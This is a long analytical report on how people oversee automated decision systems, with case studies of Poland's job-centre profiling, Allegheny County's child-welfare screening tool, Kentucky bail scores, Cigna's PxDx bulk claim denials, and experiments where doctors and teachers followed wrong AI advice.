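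McGee and Vasquez both looked away from the road, but Vasquez was a trained employee whose whole job was to supervise an experimental car, while McGee was a customer using a finished product. The NTSB has also warned that names such as "Autopilot" can confuse the public about what a car can do. Vasquez therefore had less excuse than McGee, but this does not make Uber less responsible than Tesla, because Uber chose, trained and supervised her and had a camera pointed at her.

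The Florida verdict has not ended the prosecution of drivers or settled how other cases will divide responsibility. After a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in December 2019 and killed two people, prosecutors charged its driver with vehicular manslaughter. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, which makes it harder to blame the crash on a failure to supervise the system. Other cases will settle before a jury can divide the blame, as Uber's did with Herzberg's family. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports another such settlement in September.

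## Risk scores in public offices in Poland, Allegheny County and Kentucky

Unlike Uber's test car, which had a camera recording where the operator was looking, public offices that use risk scores seldom have a record of what officials paid attention to. Often they know only how many times officials changed the computer's answer. Clerks in Poland's job centres almost never changed it, but workers at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania and judges in Kentucky often went against the score.

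### Poland's three profiles

In 2014 the Polish government began sorting unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The country's job centres, in almost 350 towns and cities, could not afford to help everyone. In 2011 fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received any active support, such as training or a subsidised job.

The computer worked out the profile from 24 pieces of data, according to *Poland*, an AlgorithmWatch article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas. Eight of them, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment, came from the person's registration. A clerk collected the other 16 in an interview, matching what the person said to a list of answers on the screen. The list had 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. Each answer earned 0 to 8 points, according to GISWatch, a publication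 on digital rights. The software combined the points into two totals, for "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to enter it, and compared the result with fixed boundaries.

| Profile | Typical members | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Qualified people likely to find work soon | 2–5% | Job placement and a few other services |
| II | People who lack skills or education | About two thirds | The widest range, with penalties for not cooperating |
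| III | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction | About 30% | Very little in practice |

The boundary between the second and third profiles therefore mattered a great deal. People had no right to know how the computer had assessed them, and they could not challenge the result or demand that a human reconsider it. The only safeguard was the clerk, who could reject the computer's profile and choose another. Early statistics suggest that clerks did this in just under 1% of cases, and later research found a rate below 4%.

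### Why the clerks seldom disagreed

The clerks relied on the computer even though, in a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

Niklas attributes the low rate mainly to lack of time, but also to clerks' fear of trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The procedure added to both problems by requiring clerks to give a justification only when they changed the profile. The labour ministry also wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions, which is hard to reconcile with inviting clerks to depart from the computer's answer.

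Clerks had little basis for objecting to a profile. The software calculated the score without showing them how, and the ministry kept the formula secret because it thought unemployed people would manipulate their answers. Clerks also had no clear standard for a correct profile. The law called for help appropriate to each person's needs, but the ministry had tuned the formula to put about 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. The ministry never estimated anyone's chances of finding work. In 2015 it quietly changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, which by its own estimate affected the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed.

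If each person's needs matched only one profile, the two versions of the formula cannot both have been right about those people, and at least one version misplaced 5% or more of everyone it scored. Clerks who rejected 1% of profiles could have corrected at most a fifth of those mistakes, even if every rejection was justified.

Clerks could also change a profile without rejecting it. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who disliked the algorithm so rarely corrected it. They found that policy and working conditions discouraged open corrections, and that some clerks worked around the system instead. A clerk who entered the answers could choose ones that would produce a different profile. Niklas also reports that clerks sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person's expectations.

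Workarounds like these gave some clerks more influence than the statistics show, though not necessarily for the better. A sympathetic clerk could get someone onto a training course, but a clerk in the next office might enter the same person's answers exactly as given. Supervisors could not have learned from the records that the formula was failing, because the altered answers looked like ordinary data. In many offices the computer's answer effectively settled the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment.

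The Polish clerks' behaviour is therefore a poor example of automation bias. *How Context Matters*, a later article about the same system, criticises earlier research for focusing on people's cognitive limits. It attributes the quality of the clerks' oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Warning the clerks about over-reliance would have done little, since they already doubted the score. They needed more time and a safe way to disagree with it.

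### How the Polish scheme ended

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, went to court to get information about the system and published the questions and scoring rules. The national audit office then found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The rules scored women differently from men. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to the third profile.

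Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the scheme in the Constitutional Court. The court ruled against it in 2018 on the formal ground that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use, rather than leaving this to the government. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019. The court would presumably have ruled the same way if clerks had examined every profile carefully, so its ruling was not a judgment on their oversight. Still, outside institutions were able to stop a system that hundreds of offices had kept using despite their doubts.

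### Miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" a report, in which case a social worker visits the family. An unnecessary visit can harm a family, but failing to make a needed visit can leave a child in danger.

In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of items from public records into a score from 1 to 20. For each child, one model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home, and another estimates the chance of a further report. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still close it if a supervisor approves.

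A technical fault then made some of the scores wrong. When the tool looked up certain facts about a family, the database returned zero even though the records contained something else. Most scores were still correct or close to it, but some were far off. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors themselves, but because the county made the fault public, they could study how officials treat wrong scores in real cases of suspected abuse.

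In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what the workers had done. They analysed 11,802 reports, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

| Group of cases | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All cases, both before and after the tool | About 45% |
| Correct score in the mandatory range, before the tool | 58% |
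| Correct score in the mandatory range, after the tool | 71% |
| Shown to the worker as mandatory | 66% |
| Wrongly shown as mandatory | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

The tool changed which families the county investigated, but not how many. Workers did not follow it blindly. They closed 34% of the cases it labelled mandatory, and 43% of those that had the label by mistake. Since the 34% includes the mistaken labels, workers must have rejected wrong labels more often than correct ones, so they were not overriding the tool at random.

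Workers did better with scores that were too low. When the correct score was in the mandatory range, they screened in about the same share of cases whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, inflated scores made little difference to workers' decisions, but most families mistakenly labeled mandatory still got a visit. Some of those visits were probably reasonable, because many of the errors were small and workers may have had other grounds for concern.

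A correct score is only what the model should have produced, so a decision that agrees with it is not necessarily right. The social workers' visits provide some separate evidence. Among the families screened in with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The call workers seem to have recognised real problems that the displayed score did not reflect.

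The call workers do not seem to have noticed the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have detected it if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. A call worker can correct one family's score after another without realising that the same bug caused all the errors. To find the bug, someone has to look at many cases together.

### What the hotline workers had that the Polish clerks lacked

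*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarised the Allegheny study as a lesson in avoiding "the so-called token human problem", one of the few published uses of a phrase close to "human token". The report credited the workers' autonomy. Autonomy matters but cannot be the whole explanation, because the Polish clerks also had the formal power to reject a result.

The hotline workers had information independent of the score. They heard the call, and they could open the county's records, where the family's history was correct even when the tool had read it as zero. The Polish clerks were better informed in one respect, because they spoke to the person being scored. But they had to convert the conversation into answers for the computer, and they had no separate record of the person's "readiness" for work to compare with the result.

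The two groups also had different jobs. A hotline worker had to decide whether to investigate a family, with the score as one consideration among several, and so had a reason to form an opinion on every case. A Polish clerk had to accept or reject a profile that the computer had already chosen, and could do so without forming an opinion.

Both systems made disagreement harder. In Allegheny, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a mandatory case, and they closed a third of such cases. A supervisor who approves the decision shares responsibility for it, which may be easier on staff than writing a justification that a supervisor might later hold against them. I infer this from the two procedures, which nobody has tested against each other.

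De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the call workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New recruits may never become as skilled at reading raw records, which was Bainbridge's worry about the successors of manual plant operators. The study shows that the workers resisted many wrong scores, but it cannot show which of these conditions made the difference, because the researchers could not vary them. It also covers only the first 17 months of the tool's use.

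### Kentucky's judges and bail

A judge who sets bail often doesn't find out how the decision turned out, unlike a hotline worker, who may learn within weeks whether a visit uncovered a problem. Bail is money that a defendant may have to put up to go home until trial. In 2011 Kentucky made a risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions, with a score for how likely the defendant was to miss court or be arrested again.

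The law professor Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail after the law took effect, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, with larger increases for those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared.

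Total releases rose only slightly, even at first, because some of the people who no longer had to post bail could have paid it and gone home anyway. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also increased.

The judges' drift could be what psychologists call "algorithm aversion", the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes. It could also be habit, and Stevenson's finding does not show which. The feedback judges receive would also push them toward ignoring the tool. If a judge follows the tool and releases someone who commits a crime, the mistake is visible and may reach the newspapers, but nobody finds out when the judge detains someone who would have come to court without trouble, because a person in jail has no chance to prove it. A judge could therefore see several of the tool's failures and none of their own, even if the tool was better on average.

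The drift shows that Kentucky's judges had real power over the outcome and used it. The same gap in the evidence makes it hard to tell whether their overrides corrected the tool's errors or undid its benefits, and the rise in missed court dates and crime means the tool's advice was not obviously right. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a diagnosis can usually be checked, at least in principle, but any prediction of behaviour, by a person or a machine, will sometimes be wrong.

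### How overrides can create a racial gap

Researchers can see whom overrides affect even when they cannot tell whether each override was right. Alex Albright examined these effects in a 2019 working paper on Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. As De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise it, the gap between the incarceration rates of Black and white defendants grew after the state introduced the scores, partly because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black, and partly because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often than judges elsewhere.

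The second cause can produce a gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants identically. Suppose the tool recommends release for 200 low-risk defendants in two counties, and the judge in one county follows it more often:

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 80 | 20 | 90% |
| County B | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Released in both counties | 96 of 120 (80%) | 54 of 80 (67.5%) | |

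The tool recommended release for everyone, and neither judge favoured anyone by race. Yet white defendants' release rate was 12.5 percentage points higher, because more of them were in the county where the judge followed the tool.

*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on the *Kentucky Law Journal*'s website, suggests that the algorithm may be correct and that judges introduce bias by overriding it. It recommends regular training for judges. Training might help a judge who unknowingly holds Black defendants to a stricter standard, but it would close the gap between counties only if it led their judges to follow the tool at similar rates. A racial difference in overrides does not prove that the scores were correct, because the scores and the overrides can both be biased.

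In Allegheny County, the researchers found no comparable effect. After the county introduced the tool, workers screened in slightly fewer Black children and slightly more white children. Among cases whose correct score was in the mandatory range, the share screened in rose for both groups, slightly more for white children. That share did not appear to vary with neighbourhood poverty. Human discretion does not always widen disparities, but an office that records only total overrides could not tell whether it had done so.

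### Teachers who correct an AI's marks

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) compares the same wrong answer from a person and from a machine, which none of these offices could do. In the study, 1,339 teachers in Greece each saw one student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of the five answers were right. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an algorithm had. The mark was too harsh for some exercises, which had four right answers and deserved 8, and too lenient for the rest, which had only one right answer and deserved 2.

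The teachers then gave their own mark. The researchers measured how far it was from the correct mark and called this distance the "grading fairness gap". Despite its name, it measures accuracy and does not compare groups of students. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3 points.

| Mark on the exercise | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
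| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers let more of the error stand if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. The remaining gap was 22% larger after adjustment for differences such as teachers' subject, age and region, and about 14% larger in the unadjusted averages. For lenient marks, the difference between the AI and the colleague was not statistically significant.

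The label mattered less than the teachers' difficulty in correcting either kind of mark. They could work out the right answer from the list in front of them, yet when the original mark was wrong by 3 points, the average teacher's mark was still 1.4 to 1.9 points off. They also stayed further from the correct mark when the original was too lenient. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a similar pattern among judges in Maryland, who, for violent offences, tended to accept sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high. Teachers may simply be reluctant to give a child 2 out of 10, whether or not an AI is involved.

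Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers' belief in the algorithm's competence explains most of their extra deference to harsh AI marks. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own mark, so some may have been justifying that mark. The paper also reports that teachers generally rated human graders as more able than algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation. The effect appeared most clearly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. If this pattern holds up, it would be a mistake to choose AI's most enthusiastic users to oversee it.

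The task was much easier than most real oversight, since few reviewers receive a list of which parts are wrong. The teachers also had no student waiting for the result. But the researchers had planted the error, so they knew what every teacher should have done, which no one could know about a judge in Kentucky.

### What an override rate leaves out

The grading experiment shows another weakness in counting overrides. A teacher who raises the AI's harsh mark from 5 to 6 has overridden the AI but left two thirds of the error in place. An office that counted changed marks would record this as a successful intervention.

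A low rate of changed results does not prove that the overseers are human tokens. In Poland, the count missed some of the clerks' influence. The case against Polish oversight rests on other evidence, especially the offices that deferred to a computer they considered useless. A low rate is more informative when there is independent reason to think the machine makes many mistakes, because overseers cannot have corrected more errors than the number of results they changed.

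A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight either. In Allegheny County, only the recalculated scores showed that workers were more likely to close the cases that had been mislabeled. In Kentucky, frequent disagreement with the tool coincided with a wider racial gap, and no one could establish how many overrides were justified.

Other offices could use the Allegheny method without waiting for a scandal. They would have to keep the score that each official saw, recalculate it later from corrected records, and check whether officials departed from it more often when it was wrong. They could also compare those departures across courts, offices and groups of people. However, recalculation only finds errors in the data, so it would miss a model that scores a family's risk wrongly even when the records are correct.

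## Cigna's bulk denial of medical claims

Public offices rarely record how long an official looks at a case, but internal documents from the American health insurer Cigna included an average for its doctors' claim denials. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica published the figures in March 2023 after an investigation with the news organisation The Capitol Forum. Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate.

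### How PxDx works

The denials came from a process that Cigna calls PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". After a patient has a test, the doctor sends the insurer a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of conditions that justify the procedure. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim is batched with other mismatches and sent to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.

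Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed whole batches electronically without seeing any patient records. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, adding that fifty claims took ten seconds.

Cigna introduced PxDx to save money on small bills. A nurse and a medical director had to review an ordinary denial, which could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests cost about as much, so it was often cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It added the test to PxDx after its staff estimated that this would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denied claim.

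Claims like these had never had a careful medical review for PxDx to replace. The check on PxDx denials seems to have been nominal from the start, whereas Uber's check on its test cars weakened as the company removed protections one by one. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the team behind PxDx, told ProPublica that the denials were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse".

### The time a review would take

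Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. The table shows what longer reviews would have required, assuming a full-time doctor works 320 hours in two months.

| Time per claim | Total hours | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | about 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | about 78 |

A few medical directors signed most of the denials. One denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, and two others denied more than 80,000 and 63,000. At the average speed, the first director would have spent about 40 hours on PxDx in those two months. At five minutes per claim, the same work would have taken about five years.

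The figure of 1.2 seconds per claim is a small fraction of the 20 seconds reported for target reviews in Gaza. Even 1.2 seconds may overstate the attention each claim received, because a doctor who signs fifty denials with one click hasn't considered the claims individually.

Muney called manual review an "administrative hassle" that would mean hiring many more medical directors, and the table supports his claim about hiring. It is less clear that manual review would have been too expensive. If a doctor costs $200 an hour, a five-minute review costs about $17, well below the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each denied nerve test. Collecting the patient's records would add to the cost, but Cigna could have chosen some form of partial review.

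### Why no psychological bias is needed

Unlike the students in the flight simulator, who could have checked the computer against a gauge, a doctor who never opens the patient's file has nothing to check the software against. Even the Cigna doctor who trusted computers least would have let nearly all the same errors through, given the same screen and the same batch of claims.

Cigna's own account leads to much the same conclusion. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in which both sides of a lawsuit set out their positions, Cigna's lawyers wrote that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" on the claim. But the software had already compared the procedure and the diagnosis with the policy. A director who repeated the comparison could catch a software fault but had little chance of noticing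 that the treating doctor had entered the wrong code or that the patient had an unusual reason for needing the test. The directors lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims did not even state the patient's race or gender.

Directors also received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Cigna says the directors have no incentive to deny claims, which may be true of their pay, but a scorecard that counts cleared cases gives them no reason to slow down.

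Nobody outside the company knows how often a director refused to sign a denial. According to the former doctors, the spreadsheet figures were totals of denials, so they give neither an override rate nor a detection rate. The case for calling the directors human tokens depends on what they could see and how long they looked.

A doctor who consults a patient's records can still wrongly deny a claim. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test because his own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, calling the test medically unnecessary. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although only a test could have documented one. An independent reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

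### What the signature was for

Even if the doctors added little, Cigna could not leave the denials to its software, because many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and apply medical expertise. The doctor's signature made a denial based on a mismatch between two codes look like the result of that process.

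A former Cigna executive who helped conceive the programme said that "we thought it might fall into a legal gray zone", but that the company's lawyers approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator wrote that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with state law. After the investigation appeared, state insurance commissioners and federal lawmakers asked Cigna for more information, as Becker's reported in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*.

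Cigna points out that Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, also rejects bills automatically when the codes don't match, and gives the treating doctor no chance to discuss the decision with another doctor. According to ProPublica, however, Medicare's system stops wrongly coded bills and does not reject payment on medical grounds. Cigna made a medical judgement when it told patients by letter that their care had not been medically necessary. An automatic letter asking the treating doctor to correct or explain the code would have been more honest, because it would not have implied that a doctor had considered the case.

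### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as a way to pay clinicians faster for a small number of relatively cheap procedures, about 50, and says the software pays 94% of the claims automatically. It says nobody goes without care because of the review, which takes place after treatment. If the codes don't match, the treating doctor can resubmit the claim with a new diagnosis code or appeal. Patients who used an in-network provider should not receive a bill for a denied claim. Cigna also says the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs.

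These are good reasons to think that a typical PxDx error does less harm than a wrong decision about surgery, but they do not show that the denials were correct. If 94% of claims pass and the other 6% were the 300,000 denials in two months, the software handled about five million claims in that time. It could have been right about every payment and still wrong about a large share of the denials.

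In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. Matching codes against a list is a very simple algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. The label makes little difference to the quality of the check, since a doctor who signs without reading provides equally little oversight whether the output comes from a list or a neural network.

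### Errors that nobody contests

The right to appeal is probably the strongest part of Cigna's defence, because an appeal can bring in information the first decision lacked. But Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave 285,000 of 300,000 denials uncontested.

Suppose that reviewers reverse half of the appeals. The same statistics could then describe two very different systems:

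| | People appeal mainly when they have a good case | People appeal regardless of how good their case is |
|---|---|---|
| Denials appealed | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Denials reversed | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Wrong denials that nobody appealed | 5,700 (2% of 285,000) | 142,500 (50% of 285,000) |
| All wrong denials | 13,200 (4.4%) | 150,000 (50%) |

People have many reasons not to appeal. Some accept that the insurer was right. Others never receive a bill because the provider absorbs the cost, or their doctor resubmits the claim with a different code. Some decide that a few hundred dollars isn't worth months of letters. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, said insurers know when patients "will grumble but still write a check".

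The reversal rate is no more reliable. A reviewer may overturn a sound decision because new evidence has arrived, and an internal reviewer may uphold a bad one, as happened in van Terheyden's case. To estimate the true error rate, independent doctors would have to decide a random sample of denials afresh from the patients' records, including denials that nobody contested.

### The lawsuits against Cigna

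Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California narrowed the case in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), which dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits. Three of the six plaintiffs also lost their other claims, because Cigna produced evidence that their bills had never gone through PxDx and these plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary.

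However, the judge sided with the remaining plaintiffs on the doctors' role. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge disagreed that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and called this reading an abuse of Cigna's discretion to interpret the plans. He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. A judge must assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what the doctors did.

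The case has moved slowly since then. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the parties reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, with further filings on that question until March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. Plaintiffs in *Snyder*, a similar lawsuit over PxDx under way in Connecticut, are sharing the questioning of Cigna's witnesses with the plaintiffs in this case.

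### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth, another large insurer, in Minnesota over a tool called nH Predict. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses the tool to predict how long patients will need nursing facility care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions to deny care in place of doctors' decisions, and that it required staff to keep close to them. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions.

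The alleged failure at naviHealth differs from the one at Cigna. Some of naviHealth's care coordinators work directly with patients and facilities, so they may learn things that the prediction leaves out, much as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did. If the allegation is true, they knew enough to disagree but had reason to fear the consequences. Changing how managers judge their staff might solve that problem, but having staff open more files would not.

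The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) should produce better evidence. In March, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. The company must also provide its internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, but not the tool's source code. The order cites a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That increase is a good reason to investigate, but it cannot show how many of the extra denials were wrong or whether staff felt free to depart from the predictions.

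In May the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) postponed several deadlines. By August, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

While Cigna was using PxDx, section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that its process complied because medical directors approved or denied the claims. Cigna could argue this because the rule did not specify what the decision-maker had to look at, but a judge later rejected the argument.

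Since January 2025, a newer, more specific California law, Senate Bill 1120, has barred insurers from letting AI or similar software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician who decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Arizona has since adopted a law that requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgement. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, have also required insurers since 2024 to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances.

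A duty to consider the patient's history is easier to enforce than a general duty to decide, because computer logs can show whether the reviewer opened the record and for how long, though not whether the reviewer thought about it. It is still unclear how far these laws have changed reviewers' work.

Federal law also limits what the states can do. In the UnitedHealth case, the judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them, but let the breach-of-contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Cigna's plans contained a similar promise, so both insurers now have to defend their reviews against those promises.

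## Doctors given wrong AI advice

In recent clinical experiments, doctors often followed an AI's wrong answer even though they had the scan, case notes or recorded heartbeat in front of them. Cigna's medical directors, by contrast, signed denials without opening a patient's file.

### The 2023 mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the researchers had chosen, but the radiologists believed it came from a new AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the system some credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

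| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference except when the advice was wrong. If these rates applied to the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists would have rated about 62% of them correctly and the very experienced ones about 71%. The pretend AI was right on about 70%, so the inexperienced radiologists would have done worse than the AI alone.

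Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the table cannot separate the benefit of good advice from the harm of bad advice. A wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer. Sánchez (2026) also points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make.

A smaller study from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readers' performance with and without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both ways. Of the scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable when working alone, but only 23% with the AI. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, but inexperienced readers were also the most easily swayed in the mammography experiment.

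Doctors can also miss problems that the AI fails to flag, an omission error like the one in the flight simulator. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

### Trained physicians and ChatGPT

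Doctors now also get advice from language models, which produce fluent arguments for a diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers offered half of the physicians the original recommendations and the other half a version with serious errors planted in three of the six cases.

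Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

These averages understate the effect of each error, because the second group also had sound advice in half of its cases. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the planted errors lowered the second group's average by about 23 points in the cases where they appeared.

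Every doctor in Qazi and colleagues' trial took the course, so the trial shows that the training was not enough, but not that it was useless. ChatGPT-4o is also an old model now. Later models make fewer mistakes, but Endsley's automation conundrum implies that doctors may therefore be less prepared for the ones that remain.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

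### Learning from the patients

A doctor who trusts a bad AI system might still discover that it is bad by watching what happens to patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians.

Each participant decided whether to give an experimental drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the drug had the same effect on both groups. After each decision, the participant learned whether the patient had recovered.

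| What the drug did | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating of the drug (0–100) | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised recovery from 20% to 70% | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Nothing (70% recovered either way) | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' own choices made the labels look accurate. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others, but only because more of the first group received a drug that worked. To notice that the labels were wrong, a doctor had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

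That excuse does not apply to the second experiment, where patients recovered at the same rate with or without the drug. The average participant left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover anyway. Participants still rated the useless drug at 47 out of 100 for the "less sensitive" group.

The participants knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them that the AI might be unreliable. Vinas and colleagues accept that participants who followed the label may have been sensible to defer to a classification system, as most doctors are trained to do. This justifies the treatment decisions better than the ratings, for which participants were asked what the drug had actually done. The label itself may also have mattered more than the fact that it came from an AI. An earlier version of the experiment with members of the public,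 which did not stress that the labels came from an AI, had much the same result.

### Answering before the AI does

Sterz and colleagues discuss countering anchoring by hiding the AI's answer until the doctor has given one. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think about a case before they can rely on the machine. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied cognitive forcing to AI advice in 2021 and reported that it can reduce over-reliance.

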